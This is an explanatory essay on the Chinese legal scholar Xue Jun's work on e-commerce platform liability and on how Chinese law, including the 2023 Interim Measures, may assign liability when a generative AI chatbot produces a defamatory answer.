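# Xue Jun (薛军) on AI liability and China's regulation of generative AI

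## Xue Jun's career and the legal concepts his work uses

Xue Jun (薛军) is a Chinese scholar of civil law, which covers contracts, property and compensation between private parties. He is a professor at Peking University Law School and directs its Research Center of E-commerce Law. He advised the legislative committee that drafted China's 2018 E-Commerce Law. His work on the internet deals mainly with what a company owes the people who trade on its online platform, and when it must pay for harm they cause.

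Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, raises a related problem. A chatbot can accuse a real person of an invented crime, although no human wrote the accusation. China's Interim Measures have governed generative AI services since August 2023, and the country's highest court gave judges guidance on AI disputes in September 2026. Much of the debate over who should pay still relies on concepts that Chinese lawyers developed earlier for forums and online marketplaces, the area of law in which Xue specialises.

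### Training, posts and publications

Xue took his first law degree in 1996 at Zhongnan University of Politics and Law and then worked for a year at the intermediate court in Nantong, Jiangsu province. He earned a master's degree in 2000, spent time at the University of Pisa in 2001 and completed a doctorate in Rome in 2005, the year he joined Peking University. These dates come from Peking University Law School's *电子商务法专业方向* (2024), a brochure for its master's students in e-commerce law. The brochure lists his university in Rome as Tor Vergata, but the Sino-Italian Center On Administration of Justice's undated profile, *XUE Jun*, lists La Sapienza. Tor Vergata is probably correct, since his employer's other pages also list it.

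Xue's work on e-commerce law came later. Peking University Law School's *Professor Xue Jun,Civil and Commercial Law* (2014) lists his fields as civil, commercial, comparative and Roman law; the brochure of April 2024 adds e-commerce law. The research centre grew out of an alliance of officials, companies and academics that started in September 2013, and it took its present form in 2018. According to the brochure, it works extensively with government departments and internet companies, and large platform companies take part in its teaching. These ties give Xue a good view of how platforms operate, but they may also influence his judgment of what the law should require of them.

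He still held the professorship and the directorship in 2026, when he used both titles on the slides of his talk *The online business platform as rule maker and rule enforcer*. The brochure also names him as vice-dean of the law school, but it is uncertain whether he has kept that office since April 2024.

Xue (2018) recounts in *中国の電子商取引立法における主要課題* (roughly, "main issues in China's e-commerce legislation") that the Financial and Economic Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, invited him to serve as an expert adviser. The committee began work on the e-commerce law at the end of 2013 and finished a draft in November 2016, which had its first reading that December. The legislature passed the law on 31 August 2018. The Sino-Italian Center's profile lists the advisory post without dates, so it is unclear whether the appointment outlasted the bill. A résumé on the site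 of the ADNDRC, a body that settles domain-name disputes, describes a different scholar, Xue Hong of Beijing Normal University, as chief expert for the same law.

The 2018 article is the fullest statement of his views in a language other than Chinese. It began as a talk at the University of Tokyo in January 2017, and a Japanese law journal printed it in translation. It analyses the first-reading draft, so the article numbers and wording it cites differ from those of the final law. In June 2021 he lectured in Shanghai on platform liability, according to Tongji University's notice *Platform Liability in Electronic Commerce Law* (2021), which gives little beyond the title, time and room. The 2026 slides, in English, are on the website of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law.

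These sources contain very little about AI. The slides reproduce one article of a 2026 regulation that lets merchants and consumers insist that a person decide their complaint if a platform handled it "solely through artificial intelligence or other technical means". Xue presents this as a procedural safeguard and doesn't discuss the technology further. Neither the Tokyo article nor the slides discuss generative AI. Peking University's AI website has a profile of him, *Jun Xue*, but it lists his fields as civil and commercial law, Roman law and Western legal history. His journal articles and press comments in Chinese may say more, and even one about chatbots would be better evidence than any inference from his views on marketplaces.

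### Which rules bind a court

Chinese rules on technology come from several bodies and differ in legal force. Statutes rank below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can pass them. A bill usually goes through three readings, as Xue explains in the Tokyo article, and legislators can change it extensively after the first. The E-Commerce Law and the Civil Code are both statutes. The Congress adopted the Civil Code on 28 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021 (Fudan University, *理论学习参考*, 2020). Two government departments opened proposed amendments to the E-Commerce Law for public comment on 4 July 2026 (新京报, *两部门就电子商务法修正草案征求意见稿答记者问*, 2026), but this did not change platforms' duties because a draft is not binding.

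Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. The regulation on Xue's slides is a departmental rule that the market regulator and the Cyberspace Administration issued jointly, and it took effect on 1 February 2026. The Interim Measures are also departmental rules. Agencies can back such rules with warnings and limited fines, but they cannot use them to restrict private rights without a basis in higher law. In a suit for compensation, the judge must base the decision on a statute or a source of similar rank, but can still consider departmental rules in the reasoning, for example when assessing how careful a company should have been.

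A court judgment binds the parties to the case, but China has no general doctrine of precedent, so other judges may find the reasoning persuasive or ignore it. Around the start of 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim of a user to whom an AI app had given a wrong campus address, along with a "promise" of 100,000 yuan if the answer proved false. Neither side appealed and the judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, but a court in Beijing could still reason differently in another chatbot case.

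The Supreme People's Court has two instruments for guiding all the lower courts at once, one stronger than the other. The stronger is the judicial interpretation, which the court's adjudication committee adopts and judges cite much like a statute. One example is the provisions on online copyright that the Supreme People's Court (2020) adopted in 2012 and later revised to fit the Civil Code. The court's procedural rules reserve five titles for judicial interpretations, and "opinions" is not one of them.

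The SPC Opinions, the guidance on AI of 7 September 2026, are therefore the weaker instrument. They are nonetheless the first set of adjudication rules on AI from China's top court, according to 人民网's *为创新护航 为安全划界 三个案例再看人工智能应用的法律“红线”* (2026), an explainer from the People's Daily website. Lower courts have good reason to follow them. Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes on AI harms, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, and a judge who departs from the top court's stated view risks reversal. But the legal basis for a claim has to come from other law. For accidents involving self-driving cars, for instance, the SPC Opinions refer judges to the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law.

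### Who pays for a false accusation

Suppose someone falsely writes on a town's online forum that a named teacher stole money from her school. Parents stop sending their children to her for private lessons, and she wants compensation.

Her claim against the author depends on fault. Li Yongjun (2021), in *民法典侵权责任编的内在与外在体系*, explains that Chinese tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract, starts from the idea that people bear their own losses. Somebody else pays only under certain conditions, and the core ones are usually fault and damage. Fault covers both intent and a failure to take due care. Article 1194 of the Civil Code applies this to the internet by making users and service providers liable if they infringe another person's rights online. Li Yiyi (2025), in *《民法典》第1194条(网络侵权的一般规定)评注*, divides a claim for damages into six elements: a user or service provider as defendant,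 an infringing act by means of the network, an injury to someone's civil rights, fault, damage, and a causal link. An author who made the theft up is clearly at fault, but one who repeated a credible newspaper report in good faith might not be. If the teacher only wants the post to disappear, her task is easier, since preventive claims require neither fault nor damage.

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. The teacher cannot sue on this basis, because the Product Quality Law covers goods processed or manufactured for sale, and a forum post is not such a good. Su observes in *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit* that if an AI companion chatbot counts as a product, the statute applies and its producer is strictly liable. A victim would then not have to show what the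 developer did wrong. She would still have to prove a defect, and it is far from obvious that one false sentence makes a language model defective.

The company that runs the forum did not write the accusation, but it is easier to find than an anonymous author and more likely to have money. Its liability depends on the notice rule in Articles 1195 to 1197.

Under Article 1195, the teacher sends the forum a notice with her real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. The forum must promptly forward it to the author and take "necessary measures" suited to the evidence and the type of service. If it fails to act in time, it shares liability with the author for the further harm. She can then claim from either of them for pupils she loses through the forum's delay, but only from the author for pupils she lost before the notice. Wang Ying (2025), in *《民法典》第1195条(“通知—删除”规则)评注*, stresses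 that the measures are not limited to deleting, blocking or unlinking. How fast the forum must act also depends on how precise the notice is, how certain the infringement is and how serious the injury is.

Under Article 1196, the author can send a counter-notice with his identity and preliminary evidence that he infringed nothing. The forum passes this to the teacher and tells her that she can complain to the authorities or sue. If it does not hear within a reasonable time that she has done either, it must lift its measures. The procedure also protects bystanders. 新民周刊 (2020), a Shanghai news weekly, gives the example of a block that affects a third person who merely has the same name.

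Xue compared the operator's job under a similar procedure in the e-commerce draft to that of a setter in volleyball, who passes the ball and leaves the scoring to others. Supporters of the design argued that a court or agency should decide whether somebody has infringed a right, because a private company cannot give an authoritative ruling. Critics replied that an accused seller could keep selling just by declaring his innocence, while the victim's losses grew during a long lawsuit. Xue did not fully side with either group. He proposed adding insurance funds and guarantees so that victims could be paid before the litigation ended. The critics' point also applies to the teacher, since a reputation can be ruined long before a court rules.

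Under Article 1197, a forum that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the author, even if nobody notified it. The words "should have known" settled an older dispute. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 said only "knew", and the Tokyo article describes how scholars disagreed over its meaning. Some read it as actual knowledge. Others thought it also covered operators who ought to have noticed, but they disagreed on whether ordinary carelessness was enough or gross negligence was required. A forum whose moderator pinned the accusation to the top of the page would struggle to avoid liability under either law.

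Scholars also disagree about what kind of rule this is. Xue traces it to the "safe harbour" in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields service providers that remove infringing material when notified of it. Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, holds that the Chinese rule is a ground for imposing liability, not an exemption from it. Cheng Xiao (2020), in *论我国《民法典》网络侵权责任中的通知规则*, treats it as an expression of the fault principle. This is broadly consistent with Xu's reading, since an operator that ignores a proper warning has been careless. The fault principle also explains why prompt removal does not always protect the forum from liability. If the forum should have spotted the post a week before the teacher wrote, Article 1197 still applies to that week.

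Cheng and Wang disagree about mistaken notices. Suppose the forum removed the accusation at the teacher's request, but the accusation was true and its author lost money because of the removal. Cheng would make the teacher compensate the author regardless of fault, Wang only if she acted deliberately or carelessly. The Code makes the sender of a wrong notice liable in tort but does not mention fault. This seems to favour Wang, because Chinese tort law requires fault by default. But the Code's article on defective products does not mention fault either, and lawyers agree that liability under that article does not require it.

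The safe harbour assumes that one party makes the content and another carries it, which Xue describes as the division between the internet content provider and the internet service provider. If the forum's own editor had written the accusation, the company would answer for it as the author, and the teacher would not need to send a notice first. Chinese content regulation similarly distinguishes producers, who must not make or publish illegal material, from platforms, which must run systems for registering users, reviewing posts and handling emergencies. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) treats ChatGPT as both a producer and a platform. Xue had already argued in Tokyo that a marketplace platform that recommends goods and takes a commission on each sale is plainly not a pure service provider, and that its liability should depend on the role it actually plays.

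## Xue's account of platforms as makers and enforcers of rules

A marketplace operator also writes the terms on which its merchants trade and punishes those who break them. When he spoke in Tokyo in 2017, Xue was already worried about the power this gives operators over small businesses. In the Tokyo article, he notes that companies such as Alibaba and JD.com had annual sales of hundreds of billions or trillions of yuan and hosted millions of merchants. He concludes that the law could no longer treat them as purely private parties, and he calls them "quasi-public" enterprises. He uses the term to justify duties that an ordinary shop does not have, such as checking merchants' identities and monitoring whether their goods are legal.

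Xue thought consumers had reasonable protection against unfair standard terms, partly because of China's consumer associations, but small merchants did not. His example is a dispute in which Alibaba kept its merchants from joining sales campaigns run by its rivals JD.com and Vipshop. The rivals reported this to the regulator but got no substantive answer.

Xue's 2026 slides return to the treatment of merchants, seven years after the E-Commerce Law took effect. He probably presented them at a United Nations colloquium in New York on 10–13 February 2026, where Shan (2026) also spoke. Xue finds that operators publish their rules, but that public consultation on changes has become a "mere formality". He argues that competition for consumers leads operators to sacrifice merchants' interests, most visibly through "refund-only" rules, which let buyers get their money back and keep the goods. Operators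 often penalise merchants without properly explaining the facts, and appeals are weak. Some also use their rules to interfere with merchants' prices. The slides give no figures or cases, so these criticisms rest on Xue's knowledge of the field.

### One merchant's penalty

Suppose a merchant sells electric kettles on a large platform. The platform's operator introduces a rule that lets it deduct money from merchants who sell poor-quality goods. A few weeks later, its data model ranks her kettles near the bottom, so the operator takes 5,000 yuan from her account and hides her listings.

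The E-Commerce Law first regulates how the operator makes such a rule. Article 32 requires the operator to follow principles of openness, fairness and impartiality, and to set out rights and duties on matters such as product quality and leaving the platform. Under Article 33, the operator must keep the rules, or a link to them, in a prominent place on its homepage. Article 34 requires the operator to use its homepage to invite comments on any change, and to publish the new text at least seven days before it applies. If the merchant rejects the change, she can leave, and the old rules govern what the operator owes her.

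A merchant penalized by a platform may lose more by leaving than by accepting the penalty. Liu Quan (2020), in *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, points out that merchants are reluctant to give up the reputation they have built on one platform. A kettle seller with ten thousand good reviews, for example, would have to start again elsewhere.

Her other protection against a bad rule is the consultation, which the 2026 regulation on platform rules is meant to strengthen. Under Article 11, the operator must summarise the comments truthfully, give reasons for rejecting any, and keep the file for at least three years. Article 17 adds regular talks with affected parties on major matters, a mechanism Xue calls "soft law". Market regulators and cyberspace authorities at provincial level or above may also organise expert reviews and send the operator their opinions. But the operator still makes the decision. If nobody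 inspects the files, it can run a fuller consultation and adopt the rule it wanted anyway. The draft that Xue discussed in Tokyo also required operators to file their rules with the authorities, though not to obtain approval. The final version does not require filing.

Article 35 of the E-Commerce Law bars operators from using their rules to impose unreasonable restrictions or conditions on merchants' trading and prices, or to charge unreasonable fees. The kettle seller could try to challenge her deduction under this article, but she would have to show that it was unreasonable. *论平台经营者不合理限制交易的法律规制*, a study of the article, argues that it fills gaps left by contract law and competition law but that its key terms still need clarifying. Article 27 of the 2026 regulation is more specific and bars operators from forcing merchants to accept refunds without returns, buy services they don't need,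 join promotions, trade only on certain platforms or sell below cost. None of these prohibitions covers a penalty for poor quality.

The merchant may also object to how the operator applied the rule to her. Under Article 36 of the law, an operator that warns a merchant for breaking laws or regulations, or suspends or ends its service to her, must promptly make this public, but the article does not entitle her to reasons or a hearing. Article 19 of the 2026 regulation is therefore the most useful provision for her, because it requires the operator to tell her the facts, reasons and basis for the penalty, provide a convenient way to complain and decide the complaint impartially. If only software has decided the complaint, she can insist that a person decide it. If the operator still refuses to explain the penalty, she can complain to the regulator, but in a lawsuit she would have to base her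 claim on her contract or a statute.

### When the operator shares the bill

Operators penalise merchants both to please consumers and because they may have to pay for what a merchant does. If the kettles give people electric shocks, and the operator knew or should have known this but did not take the necessary measures, Article 38 of the E-Commerce Law makes it jointly liable with the merchant.

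Under the second paragraph of Article 38, a platform operator that fails to check a merchant's qualifications or protect consumers' safety bears "corresponding liability" for harm caused by goods or services that affect life and health. Lawmakers did not define this term, which could mean joint liability, liability only for what the merchant cannot pay, or liability for a fixed share. Ni Nan and Ding Yuan (2025), in *电商平台经营者违反安全保障义务的“相应责任”解构*, reject all three and propose joint liability for only the part of the harm to which both the operator and the merchant contributed. If a buyer lost 100,000 yuan and the operator's failure contributed to 30,000 of it, the buyer could claim that 30,000 from either party but the remaining 70,000 only from the merchant. This limit matters most when the merchant has disappeared or has no money.

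In Tokyo, Xue derived the operator's duty to monitor goods from an older civil law principle that whoever opens a space to the public must keep it reasonably safe. He added that the duty should extend only as far as the operator is able to manage and monitor the space. On that reasoning, a company that can see thousands of complaints about a kettle should do more than a small website that can see very few.

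Articles 42 to 45 apply a version of the notice rule to intellectual property. Notice and counter-notice work much as they do for a forum post, but with a fixed deadline. Suppose a competitor claims that the kettle copies its patented spout, and the operator removes the listing. Once the operator has forwarded the merchant's reply, it must restore the listing unless it learns within 15 days that the competitor has complained to the authorities or sued.

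The draft that Xue analysed favoured merchants more because it had no such waiting period. The final version partly addresses the criticisms he reported, but an innocent merchant can now lose two weeks of sales, or far more if the competitor sues. A competitor who maliciously sends a false notice, however, owes the merchant double compensation. Article 44 requires the operator to publish the notices, the statements and the outcome.

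Lawmakers also changed the standard of knowledge. The draft required an operator to act only if it clearly knew of an infringement. Xue reported wide criticism that this gave companies too little reason to look for infringements. Article 45 of the final law covers operators that knew or should have known of one. It is unclear whether his advice contributed to the change.

An operator therefore has good reason to act early against a suspicious merchant. If it waits too long, it may have to compensate a consumer or a patent holder, whereas a merchant it treats too harshly may not dare to sue because she depends on it for her income.

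### Liu Quan's case for public-law limits

Liu Quan, a law scholar at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, thinks ordinary private law cannot deal with this imbalance. He argues that operators hold a "private power" similar to a state's, in that they make rules, enforce them and settle the resulting disputes. He calls it private because it comes from a commercial agreement and the operators have competitors, and power because an operator can impose its will on merchants who object.

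Xue's best evidence is a set of lawsuits that users lost. Two merchants challenged a rule of the shopping platform Pinduoduo that made sellers of fake goods pay ten times the value of the sales, arguing that this was an excessive penalty for breach of contract. A Shanghai court said the usual limits on such penalties did not fit, partly because the money went to consumers and the rule applied to a huge number of users. In a case about Tmall, an Alibaba marketplace, courts in Hangzhou upheld the company's standards for renewing merchants' contracts and declined to assess whether they were reasonable. When a player complained that the games company NetEase had banned him without warning, a court said the parties had not agreed on prior notice.

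Liu proposes that judges borrow principles from the law that restrains government. An operator should tell a merchant about a planned penalty, give reasons and hear the merchant's side. The penalty should also be proportionate, meaning the mildest measure that works. In the kettle seller's case, a court could set aside the deduction if a warning and a month to improve the product would have been enough, even though she had clicked "agree" on the rules.

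The limits have obvious drawbacks, since an operator with millions of merchants has to stop fraud quickly and cannot hold a hearing before every decision. Liu accepts that treating companies exactly like the state could raise their costs and hinder new business models, and he wants to use cost-benefit analysis to decide how far the limits go. This approach makes the proposal more reasonable but less predictable, since two judges could weigh the same penalty differently.

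Xue shares much of this. His "quasi-public" enterprise resembles Liu's holder of private power, and the procedural safeguards he presents in New York are close to those Liu asked for in 2020. He also predicts that platform rules will become the main "living law" of international trade, meaning the rules traders follow in practice. The two differ mainly over who should restrain the operator. Xue concentrates on legislation, supervision by regulators and softer tools such as consultation and compliance reports. He gives courts a narrower role, in which they may take account of competition law and public policy when reviewing whether a platform rule is valid. He does not propose a general proportionality test, and in Tokyo he even described an operator's identity checks on merchants as private acts without any public-law character. But neither text discusses the private-power theory, so he may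 be closer to Liu than they suggest.

### Penalties before the Beijing Internet Court

Liu wrote in 2020 that users very rarely sued over an operator's decision, partly because they feared retaliation. Such suits have since become more common. Fei Quan (2026) reports in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”* that the Beijing Internet Court accepted 311 disputes over platform penalties in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. The court has accepted 10,547 since it was founded, about 97 percent of them since the start of 2024.

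The figures are consistent with Xue's complaint about penalties and appeals but do not prove it, because they count all lawsuits, whether or not they succeeded, and include livestreamers and ordinary users as well as merchants. The court's vice-president, Zhao Changxin, also describes agents who make a business of recruiting penalised users and mass-producing their claims, sometimes with forged evidence. One trading company used 70 false invoices to contest a penalty for inflated prices. The court dismissed its claim and fined its legal representative.

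The ruling in favour of a user surnamed Tang is better evidence. Tang posted a text on a platform that required authors to label AI-generated material. The operator decided that the text contained unlabelled AI material, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied having used AI, appealed without success and sued. According to the Beijing Internet Court's summary, *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), the operator said that both a machine and a human reviewer had examined the text. It refused to explain how it identified AI content, saying that this would reveal technical secrets.

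The court accepted that the contract allowed the operator to check for AI content, but said the operator needed a reasonable basis for its result. Tang had written the text on the spot and could not realistically produce drafts to prove authorship, while the operator controlled the software and its findings. The operator therefore had to provide evidence or a suitable explanation. It gave neither, so the court held it liable for breach of contract and ordered it to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. The court did not need to determine for itself who or what had written the text.

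Tang's case also shows the limits of a right to human review. According to the operator, a person had already confirmed the machine's finding, but this did not help Tang, whereas the duty to explain did.

The kettle seller would have a similar argument. Fei describes an e-commerce operator that ranked goods with its own data model and deducted penalties from merchants, but could not show how the model's logic led to the penalties. Zhao says courts may cancel a penalty if the operator cannot prove the violation or explain how its algorithm identified and graded it. Courts also review how long a measure lasts. In one case, an operator froze the funds of a merchant surnamed Zhou after a payment company reported two suspected frauds. The court found that the freeze was initially justified, but ordered the operator to release the money because it had held the funds for a long time without checking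 the transactions.

Judges in Beijing have adopted part of what Liu proposes but still rely on contract law. Zhao says the judges check whether penalties progress from light to heavy and match the seriousness of the violation, which is close to a proportionality test. This weakens Liu's claim that contract law is inadequate, although the court chose these cases for publicity and courts elsewhere need not follow them.

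### The 2026 draft amendment

The draft amendment to the E-Commerce Law mostly strengthens regulators' powers. It was open for comment until 4 August 2026 (Cheng 2026, *China introduces draft amendments to protect platform companies going global*). The draft leaves the wording of Articles 32 to 36, 38 and 42 to 45 unchanged. For serious breaches of Article 35 or 38, the maximum fine would rise from 2 million to 5 million yuan, and regulators could also suspend part of the business. In exceptionally grave cases, they could fine a company up to 5 percent of its previous year's turnover.

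Xue commented on the draft the day it was released, in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, *新版电子商务法公开征求意见 专家详解有哪些变化* (2026). He said that the fine is based on turnover because many platform companies are enormous, and that it would push them to correct serious violations. He also said that the draft does not simply increase punishment, since regulators could summon companies for talks or recommend corrections, which lets the companies recognise their own problems. Both remarks are favourable, but they are short excerpts from a news report, not a full assessment.

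The draft does much less to fix the procedural problems on his slides. It adds a general duty to protect merchants' lawful rights, but it does not move the duty to give reasons or the right to a human decision from the 2026 regulation into the statute. The maximum fine for changing platform rules without public consultation stays at 500,000 yuan. Fines go to the state, so they would not get the kettle seller her 5,000 yuan back.

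The new draft's definition of a platform partly vindicates critics whom Xue had dismissed. When the law was first being drafted, they complained that lawmakers had an early form of e-commerce in mind and ignored search engines and social media. Xue replied that the law should regulate legal relationships, not business models. He also saw an advantage in a narrow definition, because a company outside it would often count as a party to the sale and could not escape liability by calling itself a third party. The new draft adds "order generation" to the services that can make a company a platform operator and matches the company's duties to the services it provides. Xie Yaowen (2026) defends the change in *回应平台经济新发展 完善数字市场治理规则*, arguing that video and social media apps now steer purchases without running complete online shops. Xie would base liability on which parts of a transaction a company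 controls, what it knows and which risks it can prevent, which is close to Xue's view that liability should follow the operator's actual role.

Liu Chunquan (2026), a lawyer in Shanghai, wants to go further in *电商平台制度要适应AI的发展趋势*. He describes platforms that organise production, storage and transport themselves and leave merchants only the sale to the public. He argues that regulators should decide whether such a company is really a seller or a producer, whatever it is called. If the operator had commissioned the kettles from a factory and counted as their producer, an injured buyer could rely on product liability without having to show that the operator should have known of the danger.

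## The 2023 Interim Measures and whether an AI provider resembles a platform

Searches under Xue's name in Chinese and English turn up no comment by him on the Interim Measures, or on whether the rules for platforms should apply to AI services, though a journal or newspaper archive may contain one. He said in Tokyo that liability should follow a company's actual role, but he was talking about marketplaces. Applied to AI providers, the remark doesn't favor any side, because scholars disagree about what the provider's role is.

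### What the Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023. Under Article 2, the Measures cover services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. A university that trains a model for research, or a bank that uses one to summarise its own files, is not covered if it does not offer the service to the public. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers such a service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. If a small firm builds a homework chatbot on a large developer's model, both may be providers.

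Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a content producer "in accordance with the law". If the service handles personal information, the provider also has the duties of a personal information processor, the Chinese term for whoever decides how and why to use people's data. The provider must also make an agreement with its registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is using the service to break the law, it must respond with measures ranging from a warning to ending the service, keep records, and report the matter to the authorities. Article 15 requires a convenient channel for complaints, with a published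 procedure and time limits for a reply. A provider that answers millions of questions a day will probably learn of many false answers through these complaints.

The 24 articles of the Interim Measures set out a provider's duties to the state and do not deal with compensation. A person defamed by a chatbot must claim compensation under the Civil Code.

### What changed between April and July 2023

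The Cyberspace Administration alone issued the draft on 11 April 2023. Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the draft as heavily weighted towards control and the final July text as a sudden turn towards innovation. The bodies that joined in issuing the final text included those in charge of economic planning, science and industry, which may explain part of the turn.

The draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public, as the comparison by Han Kun Law Offices (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, shows. The final text expressly exempts development and use that do not involve a public service. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, say that this greatly reduced companies' compliance burden during model development and reassured businesses that wanted the technology only for their own staff. The draft also required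 a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any public launch. Article 17 of the final text limits both requirements to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot probably still needs both, but a tool that removes scratches from old photographs might not.

The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no provider could have guaranteed, because a language model produces likely text and some likely text is false. Article 4 now requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the output more accurate and reliable. The rule on training data changed similarly. Under the draft, a provider had to be able to guarantee that its data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, whereas it now has to take effective measures to improve these qualities. A false answer is therefore no longer a breach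 in itself, although Article 4 still forbids infringing anyone's reputation or privacy.

The draft was also stricter about repeated non-compliant output. Once a provider found such output or a user reported it, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again, through retraining or similar means. Article 14 of the final Measures mentions retraining only as one possible corrective measure and sets neither a deadline nor a required result. It adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft lacked.

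Another deletion affects private victims. Under Article 13 of the draft, a provider that discovered or learned that its output infringed a person's likeness, reputation, privacy or trade secrets had to stop generating it and keep the harm from continuing. The final text refers only to "illegal content". A defamatory answer probably qualifies, given what Article 4 forbids, but the victim now has to argue that it does.

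The draft's penalties included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and an order to end the service, for breaches that no other law punished. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, notes that the final version dropped both. Regulators can still warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. The fines would have been small for a large technology company, and even a short suspension could cost it far more. Article 21 also leaves in place the penalties in other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Cai Peng (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, calls the final duties more restrained, which is fair, but a provider that ignores an order still risks its business.

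### Author or carrier

A provider that is the author of its chatbot's answers can be liable from the first false one if it was careless, whereas a provider that resembles a forum will usually be liable only once it knew or should have known of the problem.

The best argument for treating an AI provider as a content producer is that nobody else wrote the answer, so if the provider is not responsible as its author, nobody is. When a parent asks whether a certain woman is a good teacher and gets a reply accusing the woman of theft, the parent has contributed nothing to the accusation. The provider, or the developer whose model it rents, chose the training data, tuned the model and can change it.

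The wording of Article 9 supports this view less than it first appears to. The draft made the provider responsible as the producer of "the content generated by the product". The final text refers to the existing category of content producer in content regulation, whose duties regulators enforce. Zhong Lun explains that, besides the ban on illegal material, these producers must guard against material that is undesirable but not illegal, such as vulgar posts or ones that incite regional discrimination. Since compensation needs a basis in higher law, a judge could accept that the provider is a content producer for regulatory purposes and still apply a different category in a lawsuit.

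Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, treats the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager with a duty to review content. Yang would normally make a provider that neglects this duty pay only a supplementary share, which it could recover from the person mainly at fault. A provider that knew or should have known of the infringement would be jointly liable. Supplementary liability makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into writing a libel and then spreads it, but much less when the user asked an innocent question, because there is no other wrongdoer whose liability the provider could supplement.

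Xiong Qi (2025), writing on copyright in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, criticizes China's governance documents for not clearly separating supplying content from supplying a service. Courts have usually handled unfamiliar online services by borrowing the rules for companies that store users' files. Xiong accepts that AI output differs from stored files in its source, production and use, but would still draw the analogy and treat the AI provider as an online service provider.

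This has practical advantages. Judges already know the rules, and providers do not have to check every answer in advance, which nobody could do by hand. The "necessary measures" can also adapt to the technology, and Xiong would let these measures include changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, where a specific prompt reliably reproduces infringing content. After a valid notice, the provider would also have to label the parts of the output that involve another person's work.

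Some copyright rulings support the same view. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, read judgments from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai as all holding that AI platforms do not infringe directly and need not screen what users enter. But the users they describe upload the data and write the prompts themselves, which makes them much more like people who post on a forum than the parent with a question is.

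Xu Wei would apply the notice rule directly rather than by analogy. Because Xu reads the rule as a ground for liability, there is less reason to limit it to the services lawmakers had in mind. A chatbot case has no equivalent of the counter-notice, but Xu does not consider this reason enough to reject the rule.

The text of the Civil Code is a more serious obstacle. Article 1195 makes the company share liability with a user who infringed someone's rights, but the parent has infringed no one's rights. To hold the provider liable under this article, a court would have to disregard the requirement of an infringing user, which is very close to the analogy Xu considers unnecessary.

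Other scholars have abandoned the existing categories. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, an article in Xihua University's journal, proposes a "new type of online service provider", on the ground that the provider's technology is neutral in structure but takes part in making the content. Such a provider would have to respond to complaints and take preventive steps, and would be liable only for fault. Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, would classify the output instead of the company. For their first class, output that barely changes the user's input, they would adapt the safe harbour by adding duties to warn of risks and to block infringing content promptly.

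Classifying the output is attractive because the same chatbot can polish a libel that a user drafted or invent one itself. Comparing the provider to a forum works well in the first case but badly in the second, and a single label for the company hides this difference.

### When the chatbot accuses the teacher

The teacher from the forum example would notice these differences. This time, a parent asks a chatbot about her, and it replies that she stole money from her school. The parent sends her a screenshot, and she forwards it to the provider with proof that the accusation is false.

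A forum could delete the post, and the accusation would be gone unless somebody posted it again. The chatbot has no such post, because a language model generates each answer piece by piece from probabilities that its parameters determine. The accusation may come from a false page in the training data, from information about another person with the same name, or from the way stories about teachers and missing school money tend to continue. Deleting the parent's conversation does not remove any of these sources. If the chatbot searches the web before it answers, the source may also be a live page, which the provider can exclude from its searches but cannot take down.

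In a hypothetical case where the model makes the accusation in one of every fifty answers about the teacher, and 200 more parents ask about her, the chance that at least one of them reads it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. A filter that catches nine out of ten accusations lowers the chance to about 33 percent. Retraining might reduce it further, but it is slower and more expensive, and the accusation may still appear when a parent words the question differently. The provider could also block every answer that contains her name, but then the chatbot couldn't give answers that name anyone else who shares it.

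If a court treats the provider as the author, the teacher can establish liability without giving notice. She could claim for pupils she lost before she complained if she showed that the provider was careless, perhaps because it had no safeguard against accusing private individuals of crimes. Separately, her complaint would alert the provider to the content for the purposes of Article 14 of the Measures. The provider would then have to stop generating the accusation, take corrective measures and report the matter, and the regulator would check that it did.

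Xiong's test is whether a prompt reliably reproduces the infringement. It was designed for copyright, where it is reasonable because a request for a famous cartoon character may produce that character almost every time. It would help the accused teacher less. An accusation that appears in one of fifty answers can still ruin her reputation, but it would probably fail the test, and the provider could then install a filter and leave the parameters alone.

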